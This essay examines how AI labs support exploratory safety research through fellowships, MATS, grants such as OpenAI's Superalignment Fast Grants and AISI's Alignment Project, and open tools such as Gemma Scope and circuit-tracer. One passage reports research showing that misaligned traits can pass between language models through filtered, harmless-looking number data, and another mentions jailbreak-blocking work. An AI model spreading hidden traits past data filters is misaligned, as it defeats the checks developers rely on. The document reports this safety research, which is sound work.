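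Anthropic gives its fellows a stipend and a research budget. They work full time, remotely or from shared offices in Berkeley and London. Constellation, Anthropic's recruiting partner, handles applications and runs the Berkeley office. In the pilot, Anthropic wanted every fellow to finish as first or joint first author of a safety paper. It now asks for a public output such as a paper.

Some fellows get a job at Anthropic afterwards, and others move to safety work elsewhere. Anthropic guarantees nobody an offer.

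The length of the fellowship has changed twice. For the October 2025 cohort, Anthropic offered about two months, with four more if the collaboration was going well. This resembles the series of short contracts that discourage exploration in Manso's model, since a fellow who spent the first two months on an idea that failed could lose the other four. The 2026 program offers four months from the start, with a possible extension, which makes an early failure less dangerous.

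Four months is still short for exploratory research. Fellows are free of the lab's release deadlines, but their own deadline means that a mentor who wants them to succeed will suggest questions that can produce a paper in that time. Anthropic's interpretability program took 22 months to get from its first paper to its first large result with sparse autoencoders, so a fellow could have contributed to that work but not completed it.

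### The cost of a fellow

The terms of the pilot, as Anthropic announced them, and those of the 2026 program, from a later Anthropic job posting, allow a comparison.

| | 2024 pilot | 2026 program |
|---|---|---|
| Length | 6 months (26 weeks) | 4 months (17.3 weeks) |
| Weekly stipend | $2,100 | $3,850 |
| Total stipend | $54,600 | $66,700 |
| Monthly research budget | About $10,000 | About $15,000 |
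| Total research budget | $60,000 | $60,000 |
| Cost per fellow | About $115,000 | About $127,000 |
| Cost per fellow per month | $19,100 | $31,700 |

The cost per fellow rose by 11 percent, but the cost per month rose by 66 percent. All of the increase in the total is for the stipend. The research budget comes to the same $60,000, which fellows now spend in four months instead of six. (The pilot's budget had to cover all research costs, including payments to people who supply data. The 2026 figure is for compute, and Anthropic pays other research expenses as well, so the real increase is a little larger.)

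Higher pay probably attracts people who would otherwise take an engineering job, but it doesn't replace the lost time. If a fellow needs one month to choose a question and another to write the paper, the pilot left four months for experiments and the current program leaves two.

These totals omit benefits, office space, Constellation's fees and the mentors' time. The mentors' time may be the largest loss to safety research, because launches need the same people. If a mentor spends three hours a week on each of three fellows, mentoring takes nine hours, almost a quarter of a 40-hour week, and the fellows do 120 hours of research. Even if these invented numbers are too generous, a mentor can get far more done on an exploratory question this way than by working on it alone.

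### Why a launch can't reassign a fellow

In the pilot, fellows used only public interfaces and open models. In 2026, Anthropic says they "primarily" use such outside infrastructure. A fellow without access to an unreleased Claude model can't help test it for an upcoming launch. Each fellow's research budget is a sum of money, so an executive can't quietly divert it to serving customers, as a lab can with processors. Fellows also aren't on the staff list that a launch manager would search for help.

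The protection is much stronger during a cohort than between cohorts. Anthropic would have to cut short an agreed term to divert a current fellow's time, but it could end the whole program by not recruiting another cohort.

Working on outside infrastructure also limits what fellows can study. The Google DeepMind researchers who read Gemini 3 Pro's training transcripts needed material that only employees could see. A fellow who wants to know how a commercial model acquired an unwanted behavior may have to reproduce it in a small open model, where the cause may be different.

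A launch can still affect a fellow, mainly through the fellow's mentor. In the pilot, Anthropic promised weekly research meetings and discussion over Slack. Jack Lindsey, who has mentored fellows, belongs to the interpretability team, whose researchers audit new Claude models. In the earlier example, a lab launched a model every 13 weeks and borrowed staff for six of those weeks. At that rate, a mentor who had to work on every launch would be on launch duty for between six and about ten of a fellow's 17 weeks.

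A busy mentor can usually still find an hour a week for a fellow, but the project could suffer if decisions, such as whether to abandon a failing experiment, take longer. Fellows with little research experience need the most help with these decisions. This risk is an inference from the mentors' other duties, and no fellow is known to have complained publicly about it. A second mentor outside the lab would reduce it.

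Some fellows' work still ends up in a release. One fellow developed a way to respond quickly to new jailbreaks by blocking a whole class of them after seeing only a few examples. Anthropic calls this a key component of its ASL-3 safeguards, the stricter protections for its more dangerous models. The research helped with deployment without a launch manager having to reassign the researcher to release work, which is a good outcome for the lab. But it also shows that fellows don't always do exploratory research.

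### Subliminal learning, from question to journal

The study of subliminal learning was more clearly exploratory. Alex Cloud, Minh Le and their colleagues asked whether one language model can pass a trait to another through data unrelated to the trait. Companies often train models on text that other models wrote, and they rely on filters to remove anything harmful. If traits can pass through harmless-looking data, filtering the text could miss them.

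In the experiment, researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with, say, cats, then ask it to continue sequences of numbers such as "845, 778, 982". Nothing in the data mentions cats. They then train a second model, the "student", on these numbers and ask about its favourite animal. The student sometimes picks up the teacher's preference, and can even adopt its manner, with answers like "Purrfect! Cats, of course!"

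Misalignment can spread in the same way. Nature Asia's *人工知能* (2026), a Japanese press summary of the study, describes student models that produced harmful answers after learning from a misaligned teacher model's number sequences, even though the researchers had first removed numbers with negative associations. The effect occurred mainly when teacher and student were the same model, which suggests that the data carries a pattern specific to the model that wrote it rather than a hidden message that any model could learn.

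The project's practical arrangements helped shield it from launch deadlines. According to *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026), a follow-up study, Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which they trained through OpenAI's public service, and also showed it in Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. Anthropic's fellows therefore did much of their work on a competitor's models, using a setup that would not have been useful for a Claude launch. The mentors included Samuel Marks of Anthropic and Owain Evans, who directs Truthful AI, a safety research group in Berkeley, so the project did not depend entirely on people with launch duties at Anthropic.

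Cloud and colleagues released a first version of their paper in 2025, and *Nature* published it on 15 April 2026. If they belonged to the first cohort, as seems likely, the journal version appeared about 13 months after they started, long after a six-month fellowship would have ended. Someone has to answer reviewers and run extra experiments after the fellowship ends. Cloud's move from fellow to employee may have helped with this. Hughes's news article on the study, *The best solution is to murder him in his sleep*, describes him as a machine learning researcher at Anthropic.

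The result is still open to dispute. Cloud and colleagues acknowledged that they had tested simple traits, such as favourite animals and trees, and Nature Asia reports that they considered the mechanism unclear. The follow-up study attributes the effect to LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a training method that saves compute by adjusting a small set of added parameters and leaving the original ones unchanged. If that is right, a lab that retrains all of a model's parameters has less to worry about. Other researchers had already found the effect in one of Google's small Gemma models, so it isn't limited to OpenAI's service, but they might also have used LoRA.

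OpenAI doesn't reveal how its public service trains models, so the follow-up researchers concentrated on open ones. For the same reason, outsiders can't easily check whether LoRA explains the original GPT-4.1 results, though an OpenAI employee might be able to in an afternoon. Working through a public interface kept the project separate from launches but left that question unanswered.

### What the success rates can't show

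Anthropic has published several versions of the program's results.

| Posting | Research output | Jobs at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| For applications due January 2026 | Over 80% produced papers | Over 40% received a full-time offer |
| For cohorts from July 2026 | Over 80% produced papers in one earlier cohort | 25–50% received a full-time offer, depending on the cohort |
| Autumn 2026 | Over 65% published work | Over 35% joined to work full time on safety |

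Built In's *This Anthropic Fellowship Offers $3,850 a Week* attributes the 80 percent figure to the first cohort. If that cohort had 15 people, 80 percent would be 12, and one person more or fewer would change the rate by about seven percentage points. The later figure of 65 percent covers many more people. Recent fellows have had less time to publish, so the lower figure does not necessarily mean that the program got worse. The job figures also measure different things, since some people decline an offer.

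None of the rates measures the program's effect, because Anthropic chose fellows who had done well on several demanding tests, and many of them might have written a safety paper anyway. A useful study would compare fellows with applicants who reached the final stage and narrowly missed a place. If 60 percent of those applicants published within a year, against 80 percent of fellows, the program's effect would be closer to 20 percentage points than to 80. Anthropic has the application records needed for such a study.

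Counting papers also gives a minor extension of a known method the same credit as a surprising result. Fellows have a strong reason to choose projects that are sure to produce something, especially if they hope for a job afterwards.

The hiring rate is better evidence of why Anthropic keeps the program. A company learns much more about a candidate from four months of shared work than from an interview. The program therefore serves a business purpose even if it produces no papers, which makes it easier to defend when budgets are tight. But a fellow who accepts a job adds to the lab's safety staff and loses the protection of being an outsider, because the lab can then assign them to a launch like any other employee.

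### Tracks for reinforcement learning and machine-learning systems

Recruitment also helps explain why the program grew beyond safety. By mid-2026, applicants could choose among AI safety, AI security, machine-learning systems and performance, reinforcement learning, and economics and societal impacts. In a September notice to students, the engineering school USC Viterbi (2026) listed economics and societal impacts as a fellowship at the Anthropic Institute.

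Anthropic also changed its description of the program. In the January posting, it said the purpose was to accelerate AI safety research and foster research talent. In the posting for reinforcement learning, it says the program is "designed to foster AI research and engineering talent". Fellows can build training environments for safety tasks, but also environments "to improve Claude models at capabilities" in which they are experts. The second kind of project could directly help a future release. Anthropic calls some fellows' projects "capabilities-focused".

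The program's overall purpose has therefore changed, but the safety track may not have lost anything. Anthropic still describes that track as safety research. None of the possible mentors it names for reinforcement learning are on its January list of safety mentors, so the new track doesn't seem to be taking up the safety mentors' time. Constellation supports the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic directly supports those on capabilities projects. Anthropic also says it is working to separate the two kinds of application.

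Until it does, applicants use one portal, and Anthropic by default considers each of them for every track. A strong programmer who applies to work on safety could end up improving Claude's performance. Anthropic's postings don't give the number of places in each track, which would show whether this matters. If safety places keep growing, the other tracks are just an addition. But if safety places shrink while the total grows, the program will do less for safety research even though it looks healthier from outside.

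### OpenAI's Safety Fellowship

OpenAI (2026) announced a similar pilot on 6 April. It runs for almost 21 weeks, from 14 September 2026 to 5 February 2027. The priorities include safety evaluation, ethics, robustness, scalable mitigations, privacy-preserving safety methods, oversight of AI agents, and severe misuse. OpenAI wants work that matters for existing and future systems. Most of these subjects have obvious uses in current products, although some, such as oversight of agents, could include long-range questions.

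Fellows work with OpenAI mentors, either remotely or at Constellation in Berkeley, and must produce a substantial paper, benchmark or dataset. Exame's *OpenAI lança programa de bolsas para engenheiros e pesquisadores* (2026) reports a stipend of $3,850 a week and up to $15,000 a month for compute, the same rates as Anthropic's. That comes to about $150,000 per fellow over the full term. OpenAI gives fellows credits for its public interface but no access to internal systems, so a launch manager could make little use of the fellows.

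Critics objected to the timing. Hours before the announcement, The New Yorker had published an investigation of OpenAI by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, which covered the closure of its Superalignment and AGI Readiness teams. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI launched a safety fellowship* (2026), Farrow and Marantz also reported that OpenAI's tax filings no longer listed safety among its most significant activities. When they asked to speak to researchers working on existential safety, a company representative replied, "What do you mean by existential safety? That's not, like, a thing." Farrow pointed out the timing on social media.

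The Next Web said OpenAI had not publicly responded to the investigation's specific claims, and the company is not known to have commented on the timing. The coincidence is weak evidence of a motive. OpenAI can't have arranged dates, mentors and offices in a few hours, though it could have chosen that day to announce them.

A more serious objection is that a fellowship can't replace an internal team. Fellows with API credits and less than five months can't attempt anything like Superalignment's plan to build an automated researcher. They might still answer smaller questions that nobody at OpenAI has time for, so the fellowship is a useful addition to internal research.

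OpenAI planned to notify successful applicants by 25 July, but no public list of the first cohort or its projects is known. The fellows aren't due to finish until February 2027, so it is too early to judge their work. Since OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, mentors may be more hesitant to tell fellows that a promising idea has already failed inside the company.

### MATS

Lab researchers can also mentor outsiders through MATS (Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security), an independent non-profit. It takes about 120 fellows in each cohort and matches them with around 100 mentors, including staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The mentors' research streams each reviewed their own applications until summer 2026, when MATS centralized the review.

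According to MATS, its basic fellowship lasted ten weeks for the autumn 2026 cohort, with a stipend of $5,000 a month and $8,000 a month for compute. The following winter's fellowship lasts 12 weeks, with a stipend of $6,400 a month and up to $16,000 a month for compute on technical projects. A technical fellow could therefore receive about $67,000 in stipend and compute, as well as housing, meals and travel.

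Fellows who show promise can apply for an extension, which by default provides six more months of funding. MATS decides after hearing from the mentor and reviewing the proposed research, and has recently accepted about 80 percent of applicants. Extension fellows can later apply for another six months. A successful project from the autumn cohort could therefore run for more than 14 months, over three times the standard Anthropic term. It would have to pass two reviews, but MATS doesn't release models, so its reviewers don't have to weigh the research against a release date.

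MATS reports good results, but they have the same weakness as Anthropic's. It says that 75 percent of its pre-2026 alumni now work in AI alignment, transparency or security, and that the program has produced more than 215 publications in four years. People who apply to a safety fellowship already want to work in the field, so many of them would presumably have entered it anyway. According to an analysis of a 2025 survey of 123 MATS alumni, the respondents chose to take part and were disproportionately engaged and successful, and their opinions of how much the program helped them are subjective, not a controlled estimate.

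A lab has less control over this arrangement than over its own fellowship, because MATS selects the fellows and manages the program. The lab could still tell its employees to stop mentoring, or keep them too busy to mentor. Those mentors' fellows would suffer, but MATS also has mentors at organizations that don't sell AI models, such as the nonprofit Redwood Research.

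## Grants and academic partnerships

Unlike fellows, who usually depend on a lab employee for guidance, professors already have jobs, students and research questions. They mainly need money, computing power and access to models. A lab can provide these through several arrangements, some of which give the lab more control than others.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the research | Who does it | What the lab still controls |
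|---|---|---|---|
| The lab's own grants | Lab staff, from outside proposals | Outside researchers | The choice of winners and whether to hold another round |
| Money for an independent funder | The funder's reviewers | Outside researchers | Whether to give again |
| Joint projects | Lab staff and academics together | Both | Its employees' time and access to its models |

### OpenAI's Superalignment Fast Grants

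OpenAI announced its best-known grants, the *Superalignment Fast Grants*, in December 2023, five months after forming its Superalignment team. The company offered $10 million for research on aligning superhuman AI, in partnership with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Academic labs, non-profits and individuals could apply for between $100,000 and $2 million. Graduate students could apply for a one-year fellowship of $150,000, half as a stipend and half for compute and research costs. Applicants needed no experience in alignment, and OpenAI promised an answer within four weeks of the February 2024 deadline.

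The main grant topics matched the team's own research. They included how a strong model learns from a weaker supervisor, whether researchers could build a lie detector from a model's internals, and how AI could help people judge the work of other AI systems. OpenAI was therefore paying outsiders to extend its agenda, although it also welcomed other subjects, such as honesty.

The program may have cost OpenAI much less than $10 million. A commenter on the forum post *OpenAI's Superalignment team has opened Fast Grants* claimed that at least half of the money came from Schmidt Futures, Schmidt's philanthropic organization. In *Superalignment Fast Grants*, Aschenbrenner (2023) thanked Schmidt for his support, which confirms that Schmidt was involved but not how much he paid.

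OpenAI chose to fund a project in Oxford's engineering department. According to the University of Oxford's *Oxford Engineers Secure Prestigious OpenAI Grant for AI research* (2024), the grant would support a doctoral student, Constantin Venhoff, whose own ideas about mechanistic interpretability formed the core of the proposal. Two Oxford academics would supervise him, so nobody at OpenAI needed to manage the project.

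Oxford put the acceptance rate below 2 percent. If the average grant was $250,000 (an invented figure), $10 million would pay for 40 grants, and that acceptance rate would imply more than 2,000 applications. Many researchers evidently wanted the money, though some may have adapted existing projects to fit the call for proposals.

Oxford announced its OpenAI award in November 2024, six months after OpenAI closed the Superalignment team. OpenAI had promised decisions by about mid-March, so it may have chosen Oxford before closing the team. Venhoff could still expect his funding after the closure, so he was better protected than the team's own researchers.

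*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) acknowledges another Superalignment grant, to a co-author who also had support from Stanford Data Science. Governance was not among the research directions OpenAI had listed. A grant that pays part of a researcher's costs can therefore support work the lab didn't ask for. These two awards don't show how other recipients fared, whether OpenAI held a later grant round, or who at OpenAI read the results.

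OpenAI still awards grants, but not always for alignment. Chalfant (2026) reported in *OpenAI funds new think tank projects* that the winners of a call on AI's economic and societal effects included the American Enterprise Institute, the Tax Foundation and the Nuclear Threat Initiative. These grants may be useful, but they don't continue the work of the Fast Grants.

Labs have also supported research through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. Several awards in its *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* resemble the tests that labs run before a launch. For example, the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign is evaluating the cybersecurity risks of AI agents, and the non-profit SecureBio is testing whether agents can carry out tasks that could enable large-scale harm. A University of Toronto project on how groups of AI agents sanction one another looks more exploratory. University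 researchers can therefore be doing work similar to pre-launch testing, even though no launch manager can reassign them.

### The Alignment Project

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research organization, runs a fund in which AI companies do not choose the projects. AISI launched the fund on 30 July 2025 with more than £15 million (AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). The first backers included Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Schmidt Sciences, and Canadian and British public bodies.

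The fund soon had more good proposals than money. That November, Irving (2025), then AISI's chief scientist and a former researcher at DeepMind and OpenAI, wrote that his team had reviewed more than 800 applications and found about 100 of them very promising. He estimated the funding gap at £13 million to £17 million.

In February 2026, OpenAI, Microsoft and other new partners helped to increase funding for the UK AI Security Institute's alignment research grants. According to the institute's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, an additional £12 million brought the total to £27 million, including £5.6 million from OpenAI. The first 60 awards went to projects in eight countries, and most grants were to be between £50,000 and £1 million. If the full £27 million were spread over these 60 projects, the average grant would be £450,000, and OpenAI's contribution would pay for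 about 12 of them.

Some of these projects are far from any product launch. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are studying optimisers, the procedures that adjust a network's parameters during training. Today's optimisers produce strong models, but developers can't easily predict which of many possible solutions they will reach. The Stanford project uses an optimiser whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution. If it works at a useful scale, developers might be able to steer training away from misaligned solutions.

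The economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are applying the theory of incentives and information to AI. One of their subjects is "memory design". Developers can design an AI system to forget chosen information, which may offer ways of shaping its behaviour that aren't possible with people. This research is of little use for a release next month, so a team inside a lab might struggle to justify it.

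### Who selects, and on what terms

Applicants first submitted a short proposal, which AISI judged on relevance, feasibility, innovation, usefulness and the team's ability to deliver. The 101 shortlisted applicants then spent several weeks improving their plans with a research sponsor from the institute. A panel that excluded those sponsors assessed the final versions, and a Selection Board made the decisions.

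Companies could still have some influence. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance*, each funder "may review and score applications according to their own criteria". This rule covered Anthropic, which was already a funder when applications opened, but the guidance doesn't show whether Anthropic used this right. OpenAI wrote that its money did not influence the existing process, which is easy to believe for the first round because OpenAI joined after experts had reviewed a large pool of proposals. The same rule would give OpenAI more opportunity to influence a later round.

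An independent funder can still have ties to labs and applicants. The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development* lists an advisory board that includes a Google DeepMind scientist and Yoshua Bengio. Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit that won one of the first awards. AISI had promised to take conflicts of interest into account, so these ties don't necessarily mean favouritism. In such a small field, it would be hard to find qualified advisers with no connection to any applicant.

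The terms protect researchers from a lab's launches, but protect them less if their ideas fail. The UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) recommended that projects last four to six months if AISI funded them directly, and six to 24 months for the fund in general. Funders normally pay monthly in arrears, after researchers report on their milestones. If researchers can't complete a project and have no valid reason, the funders may end the grant or ask for part of the money back. The agreement also ends if the lead researcher moves to another university.

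This kind of grant resembles an NIH grant more than a Howard Hughes appointment because it funds a specified project rather than a person, though it is shorter than either. Anthropic's interpretability team needed 22 months to get its first large result with sparse autoencoders. A 24-month grant would just have covered that work, but a six-month grant would have ended long before the result.

Recipients own any intellectual property they develop, but the Alignment Project gets a licence to use it. AISI said it would settle any limits on publication case by case, depending on the funder and the type of project. It told applicants who expected to publish to ask their research sponsors about these limits, so a cautious applicant would want a written answer before starting.

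### OpenAI's argument for paying outsiders

OpenAI argues that labs are well placed to do research that needs frontier models and a lot of compute, but that they have no comparative advantage in "many kinds of useful inquiry". It therefore looks to outsiders for "blue-sky ideas". OpenAI also wants some research that would still be useful if today's dominant methods stopped working. It calls such research "uncorrelated", meaning that it won't fail for the same reasons as the labs' own.

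Suppose, for example, that the methods labs favour have a 60 percent chance of working on much more capable models, and that they all succeed or fail together. Another team working on those methods can't help if they fail. An outside approach with only a 20 percent chance of working, independently of the others, raises the chance that at least one method works from 60 to 68 percent.

The extra eight points count only if a lab adopts the outside method. If there is a 50% chance of that, the expected gain falls to four points. Adoption has been difficult so far. Resolution, a new non-profit whose founders include Irving, wrote that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory had yet affected how developers build the largest models.

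OpenAI's $7.5 million contribution was small for a company of its size. Sherwood News' *OpenAI’s ARR reached over $20 billion in 2025, CFO says* (2026) gives its annualized revenue for 2025, and the grant was less than 0.04 percent of that. But this is a single grant, so it doesn't show how much OpenAI spends on alignment in total. It was also useful to the fund, making up about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the money added in February.

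### The second round

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the British government both said in February 2026 that a second round would open that summer. In March, AISI's *Our priority research areas* still told researchers to expect it. But by mid-August, a notice on AISI's *The Alignment Project* said the institute was unlikely to run a similar program in 2026, although it expected to offer other academic grants.

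The notice gave no reason. Several members of the AISI alignment team that had run the fund left in 2026 to start Resolution. Neither organization is known to have said that the two events are connected. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving wrote that he was leaving for family reasons and still thought highly of the institute.

Whatever the cause, an applicant who spent the spring preparing a proposal had nowhere to submit it that summer. An independent funder protects a project from the company's launch deadlines, but researchers who want to continue after a grant ends depend on the funder's priorities and staff. Existing awards are safer because AISI has a funding agreement with each host institution.

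### Academic work with a lab's models

In a full joint project, lab employees and academics design a study together, and the lab may also contribute unreleased models. This could give academics much better data than a grant alone. But launches could then delay the work by taking up the lab employees' time, as they can for fellows.

Labs can also support outside research without taking part in it. *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (2025) received credits from OpenAI for GPT-4o, one of the company's commercial models. Public money and fellowships supported much of the labour, with funding from the Flemish government, the European Research Council and the US National Science Foundation, among others. The acknowledgments don't describe the paper as a joint project with OpenAI. They also list no conditions on publication, though acknowledgments would rarely mention them.

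Credits are a cheap way to support exploration, and they need little attention from lab staff once the company has issued them. The academics still decide what to study, but they have to work with what the company offers its customers.

### What outsiders can't reach

A researcher with credits can send a model questions and study its answers, but usually can't read its internal activations, inspect its training data, or repeat its training with one change. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gives full-scale reinforcement learning and work with full access to the internals of the most capable models as examples of what is easiest to do inside a company. Small open models are an imperfect substitute, as they are for fellows.

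More money solves only part of this problem. The Alignment Project can give its grantees cloud computing, credits for commercial models and advice from AISI's researchers, but doesn't promise them access to unreleased models.

Resolution expects some of the most capable models to remain unavailable to most outsiders for significant periods after labs develop them. Even a lab that supports an outside project may be unable to share such a model if someone else has a say in who gets access, or may refuse to share it unless the researchers invest heavily in security. A university group with three doctoral students can't easily pay for that security. This is one reason Resolution's founders want an organization of 40 to 80 people, which can spread the cost over many projects.

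Labs can provide deeper access, as OpenAI has agreed to do for Apollo Research's assessors. But those assessors will start by checking specific claims. An academic with an open-ended question has a weaker case for the same access, because she can't say in advance what she will need to see or when she will finish.

### Does the money protect exploration or replace it?

Grants to outside researchers may let exploratory research continue where a lab's own launches can't interrupt it. They may also be a small payment for others to do research the lab has stopped doing itself, and the grants would look the same in either case.

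The argument for protection is strongest for research that labs were unlikely to do on their own. Irving once thought most of the safety research he wanted to do belonged inside AI companies. He now calls that a "bad take" and thinks the companies' safety work covers a fairly narrow set of strategies, partly because of their advantages and partly because of culture and groupthink. If he is right, a grant to Bergemann and Morris funds research on a subject that OpenAI would otherwise have neglected.

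Resolution's founders also considered joining a lab, which would have given them better access to models. They stayed outside because they thought a lab's urgent safety work would gradually pull them away from their own ideas, and because they wanted to be able to speak loudly if they found alignment was very hard. They expect some of the same pull in their own organization. They are trying to raise between $100 million and $150 million, so they have an interest in persuading funders that labs can't do this research.

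Their account also partly supports the less flattering interpretation. They write that safety research at labs has "collapsed into too few total bets", which suggests that it was once broader. OpenAI's reliance on outsiders for more of the foundational work could be a sensible division of labour, but it is also what one would expect from a company that had given up long-range research and wanted to keep some connection to it.

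The dates don't establish whether OpenAI's outside grants add to its own safety research or replace it. OpenAI launched the Fast Grants while it was building up the Superalignment team, so it was adding outside research to its own. It contributed to the Alignment Project 21 months after closing that team, which fits better with replacing internal research. However, a £450,000 grant could not replace a project on the scale that Superalignment planned.

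The grant may also be too small to fully replace lost in-house research. By Kokotajlo's estimate, OpenAI lost about 14 AGI safety staff in 2024. If each cost $1 million a year including compute (an invented and possibly low figure), keeping all 14 for two years would have cost $28 million, nearly four times what OpenAI gave. University researchers cost less, so the grant pays for more hours of work than it would at OpenAI, but they don't have access to OpenAI's internal models. If OpenAI has cut its own exploratory research by more than a few people, the grant probably doesn't make up for the loss.

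The best evidence of whether grants add to a lab's own research or replace it would be yearly figures for the staff and compute the lab devotes to long-range safety research, separated by subject and starting before its first grant. If those figures hold steady or rise as the grants grow, the grants are adding to internal work. If a lab ends its own work on a subject shortly before or after it starts paying a university to study it, the grant is much more likely to be a replacement. It would also help to know whether anyone at the lab has time to test grantees' methods on its newest models, since a lab that has replaced its own researchers may have nobody left who can use the results.

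A lab could publish such figures without revealing technical secrets. Until one does, the fairest assumption is that grants add some theoretical work that labs were neglecting but do little to replace long projects that need a lab's own models.

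## Open tools and models

Unlike a grant, which ends on a set date, a tool published under an open licence can stay in use after the team that built it is gone, because the lab can't take back the copies other people have made. Outsiders can use published code to repeat an analysis or adapt it to their own question. If the lab also publishes trained components, such as sparse autoencoders, they don't have to train their own. They can also study the internals of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

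A published tool needs maintenance for as long as people use it. Software written for one model may not run on the next, and the other software it relies on keeps changing. A neglected tool can also keep running but give wrong answers. *When Are Sparse Feature Interventions Actually Localized?* (2026) describes a problem with loading Llama Scope, a public set of autoencoders for Meta's Llama 3.1. The library the researchers used didn't automatically apply two of the settings stored with the files, so the researchers wrote their own loading code. Anyone who overlooked the problem could have published results from a badly configured tool.

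A launch can take away the people who do this upkeep, even though it can't take away the files.

### Gemma Scope and its successor

Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan et al., 2024) released sparse autoencoders for Gemma 2, a family of open-weight models from Google, to help researchers outside industry who can't afford to train a full set. Its makers later cut back their own work on the method, which makes Gemma Scope a good test of whether a release preserves research.

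The autoencoders are costly because they are large. An autoencoder that learns m directions for a layer with n values has roughly 2mn parameters. The smallest Gemma 2 model has 2,304 values per layer, so an autoencoder with 16,384 directions has about 75 million parameters. One with 524,288 directions has about 2.4 billion, roughly as many as the whole model, although it covers only one layer.

With the files, a researcher can see which features a prompt activates, then strengthen or remove one and watch how the answer changes. In Google's example, strengthening a set of "pirate" features makes a Gemma model say it loves plundering instead of denying that it has preferences. Neuronpedia hosts a demonstration that requires no installation.

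In 2025 the team cut back its research on autoencoders, partly because a simpler method had been better at detecting harmful requests disguised with unfamiliar jailbreaks. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, who ran the tests, speculated that the field had invested too much in autoencoders. Gemma Scope's autoencoders for the chat model performed worse partly because Google had trained them on ordinary text instead of the model's replies. Further training on chats closed only about half the gap.

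The team still released a much larger successor that December. Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2* repeated that the team had "deprioritized fundamental research on tools like SAEs" (sparse autoencoders) but hoped others would find them useful.

| | Gemma Scope (2024) | Gemma Scope 2 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Gemma 2, in three sizes up to 27 billion parameters | Gemma 3, in five sizes up to 27 billion parameters |
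| Layers | All layers of the two smaller models, some of the largest | All layers of every model |
| Chat models | One size | All sizes |
| Components | Mainly sparse autoencoders | Autoencoders, transcoders and tools that span several layers |

A transcoder, a relative of the autoencoder, imitates one step of a model's computation. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope 2* (2025), the project involved storing about 110 petabytes of data and training more than a trillion parameters, about 37 times as many as the largest Gemma 3 model has. The team had lost its enthusiasm for the method but was evidently still able to put substantial resources into supplying it to others. The new suite also corrected some known flaws. It includes autoencoders tuned for the chat models, and a newer training technique helps them find more useful concepts.

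Google still looks after the release to some extent. Google's *gemma-scope-2-4b-it*, the page for one part of the new suite, lists a team member as the contact. It also has instructions for loading the files with SAELens, a library that David Chanin develops outside the release, so Google depends on other people's upkeep too. The original files seem to need little attention, since Gemma 2 doesn't change and they still match it. As of October 2025, one set of them, Google's *gemma-scope-2b-pt-att*, had last been changed about a year earlier.

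Outside researchers have continued to use both releases. Later papers are better evidence of this than download counts, which count a student trying a tutorial the same as a research group. In April 2026, *From Insight to Action* (2026) used the original autoencoders to help select training data. The July study that ran into the loading problem used them to test whether changes to a few safety-related features have effects as narrow as intended. In August, *When Safety Speaks a Language* (2026) used them to examine how a model's safety behaviour is related to the language of the prompt. In October, 26 months after Google released the autoencoders, *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) used them to evaluate a new training method.

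Researchers have also used the successor, Gemma Scope 2. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) used it to check whether the automatic labels on features still fit when a text changes language, script or wording. The paper aimed to audit "the interpretability stack practitioners actually use", which suggests that Gemma Scope 2 had become a standard tool within six months. *Behavioral Compositionality of Sparse Autoencoder Representations* (2026) applied it to three sizes of Gemma 3 in October, and *Cross-Layer TopK* (2026), a November paper on a new kind of transcoder, cites Gemma Scope 2.

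These papers are a sample, and some of the researchers may have ties to Google. It's hard to know how much of the work would have happened anyway. *From Insight to Action* also studied Alibaba's Qwen3, and the researchers trained their own autoencoders for it because they found no public ones, so some outside groups can evidently do this. But *When Safety Speaks a Language* used autoencoders for all 42 layers of a Gemma model, and few groups would have trained that many for a single study.

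A free tool may also keep people working on a method that deserves less attention. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) reports that autoencoders recovered only 9 percent of the known features in artificial data. If Smith and colleagues are right that the field has overinvested in the method, Google's free tool could prolong the mistake. But they also asked for more research on the method's limitations, and the audit of feature labels is an example. Outsiders can more easily settle how much attention the method deserves when they can all test the same autoencoders.

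### The circuit-tracing library

Anthropic released its circuit-tracing method in May 2025. According to Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), Michael Hanna and Mateusz Piotrowski, participants in its fellows program, led the project together with Decode Research, the organization behind Neuronpedia. Two Anthropic researchers, Emmanuel Ameisen and Jack Lindsey, mentored the fellows.

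The library draws a graph of the features that led a model to a particular answer. A user can type a prompt on Neuronpedia or run the software on a free online processor. The graph is only a hypothesis about how the model works, which the user can test by changing a feature and checking whether the answer changes as predicted. The library needs transcoders for each model, and one of its sets for Gemma 2 came from Gemma Scope, so Google's release helped outsiders use a competitor's method.

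Hanna was still working on the library nearly a year after its release. A new version in August 2025 used memory better and supported more models. In early 2026, Neuronpedia announced support for any transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models. That April, Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) reported in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers* that Hanna and Zheng Zhao had added support for a type of transcoder that Zhao and colleagues at Meta had trained. The library's recommended citation now points to Decode Research's copy of the code.

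Supporting new models is still difficult. The packaged version of *circuit-tracer* that a third party uploaded to PyPI can't run Gemma 3 on the library's usual software, so users have to switch to an experimental alternative that is slower and needs more memory. If someone like Hanna hadn't added that alternative, they would have been limited to Gemma 2.

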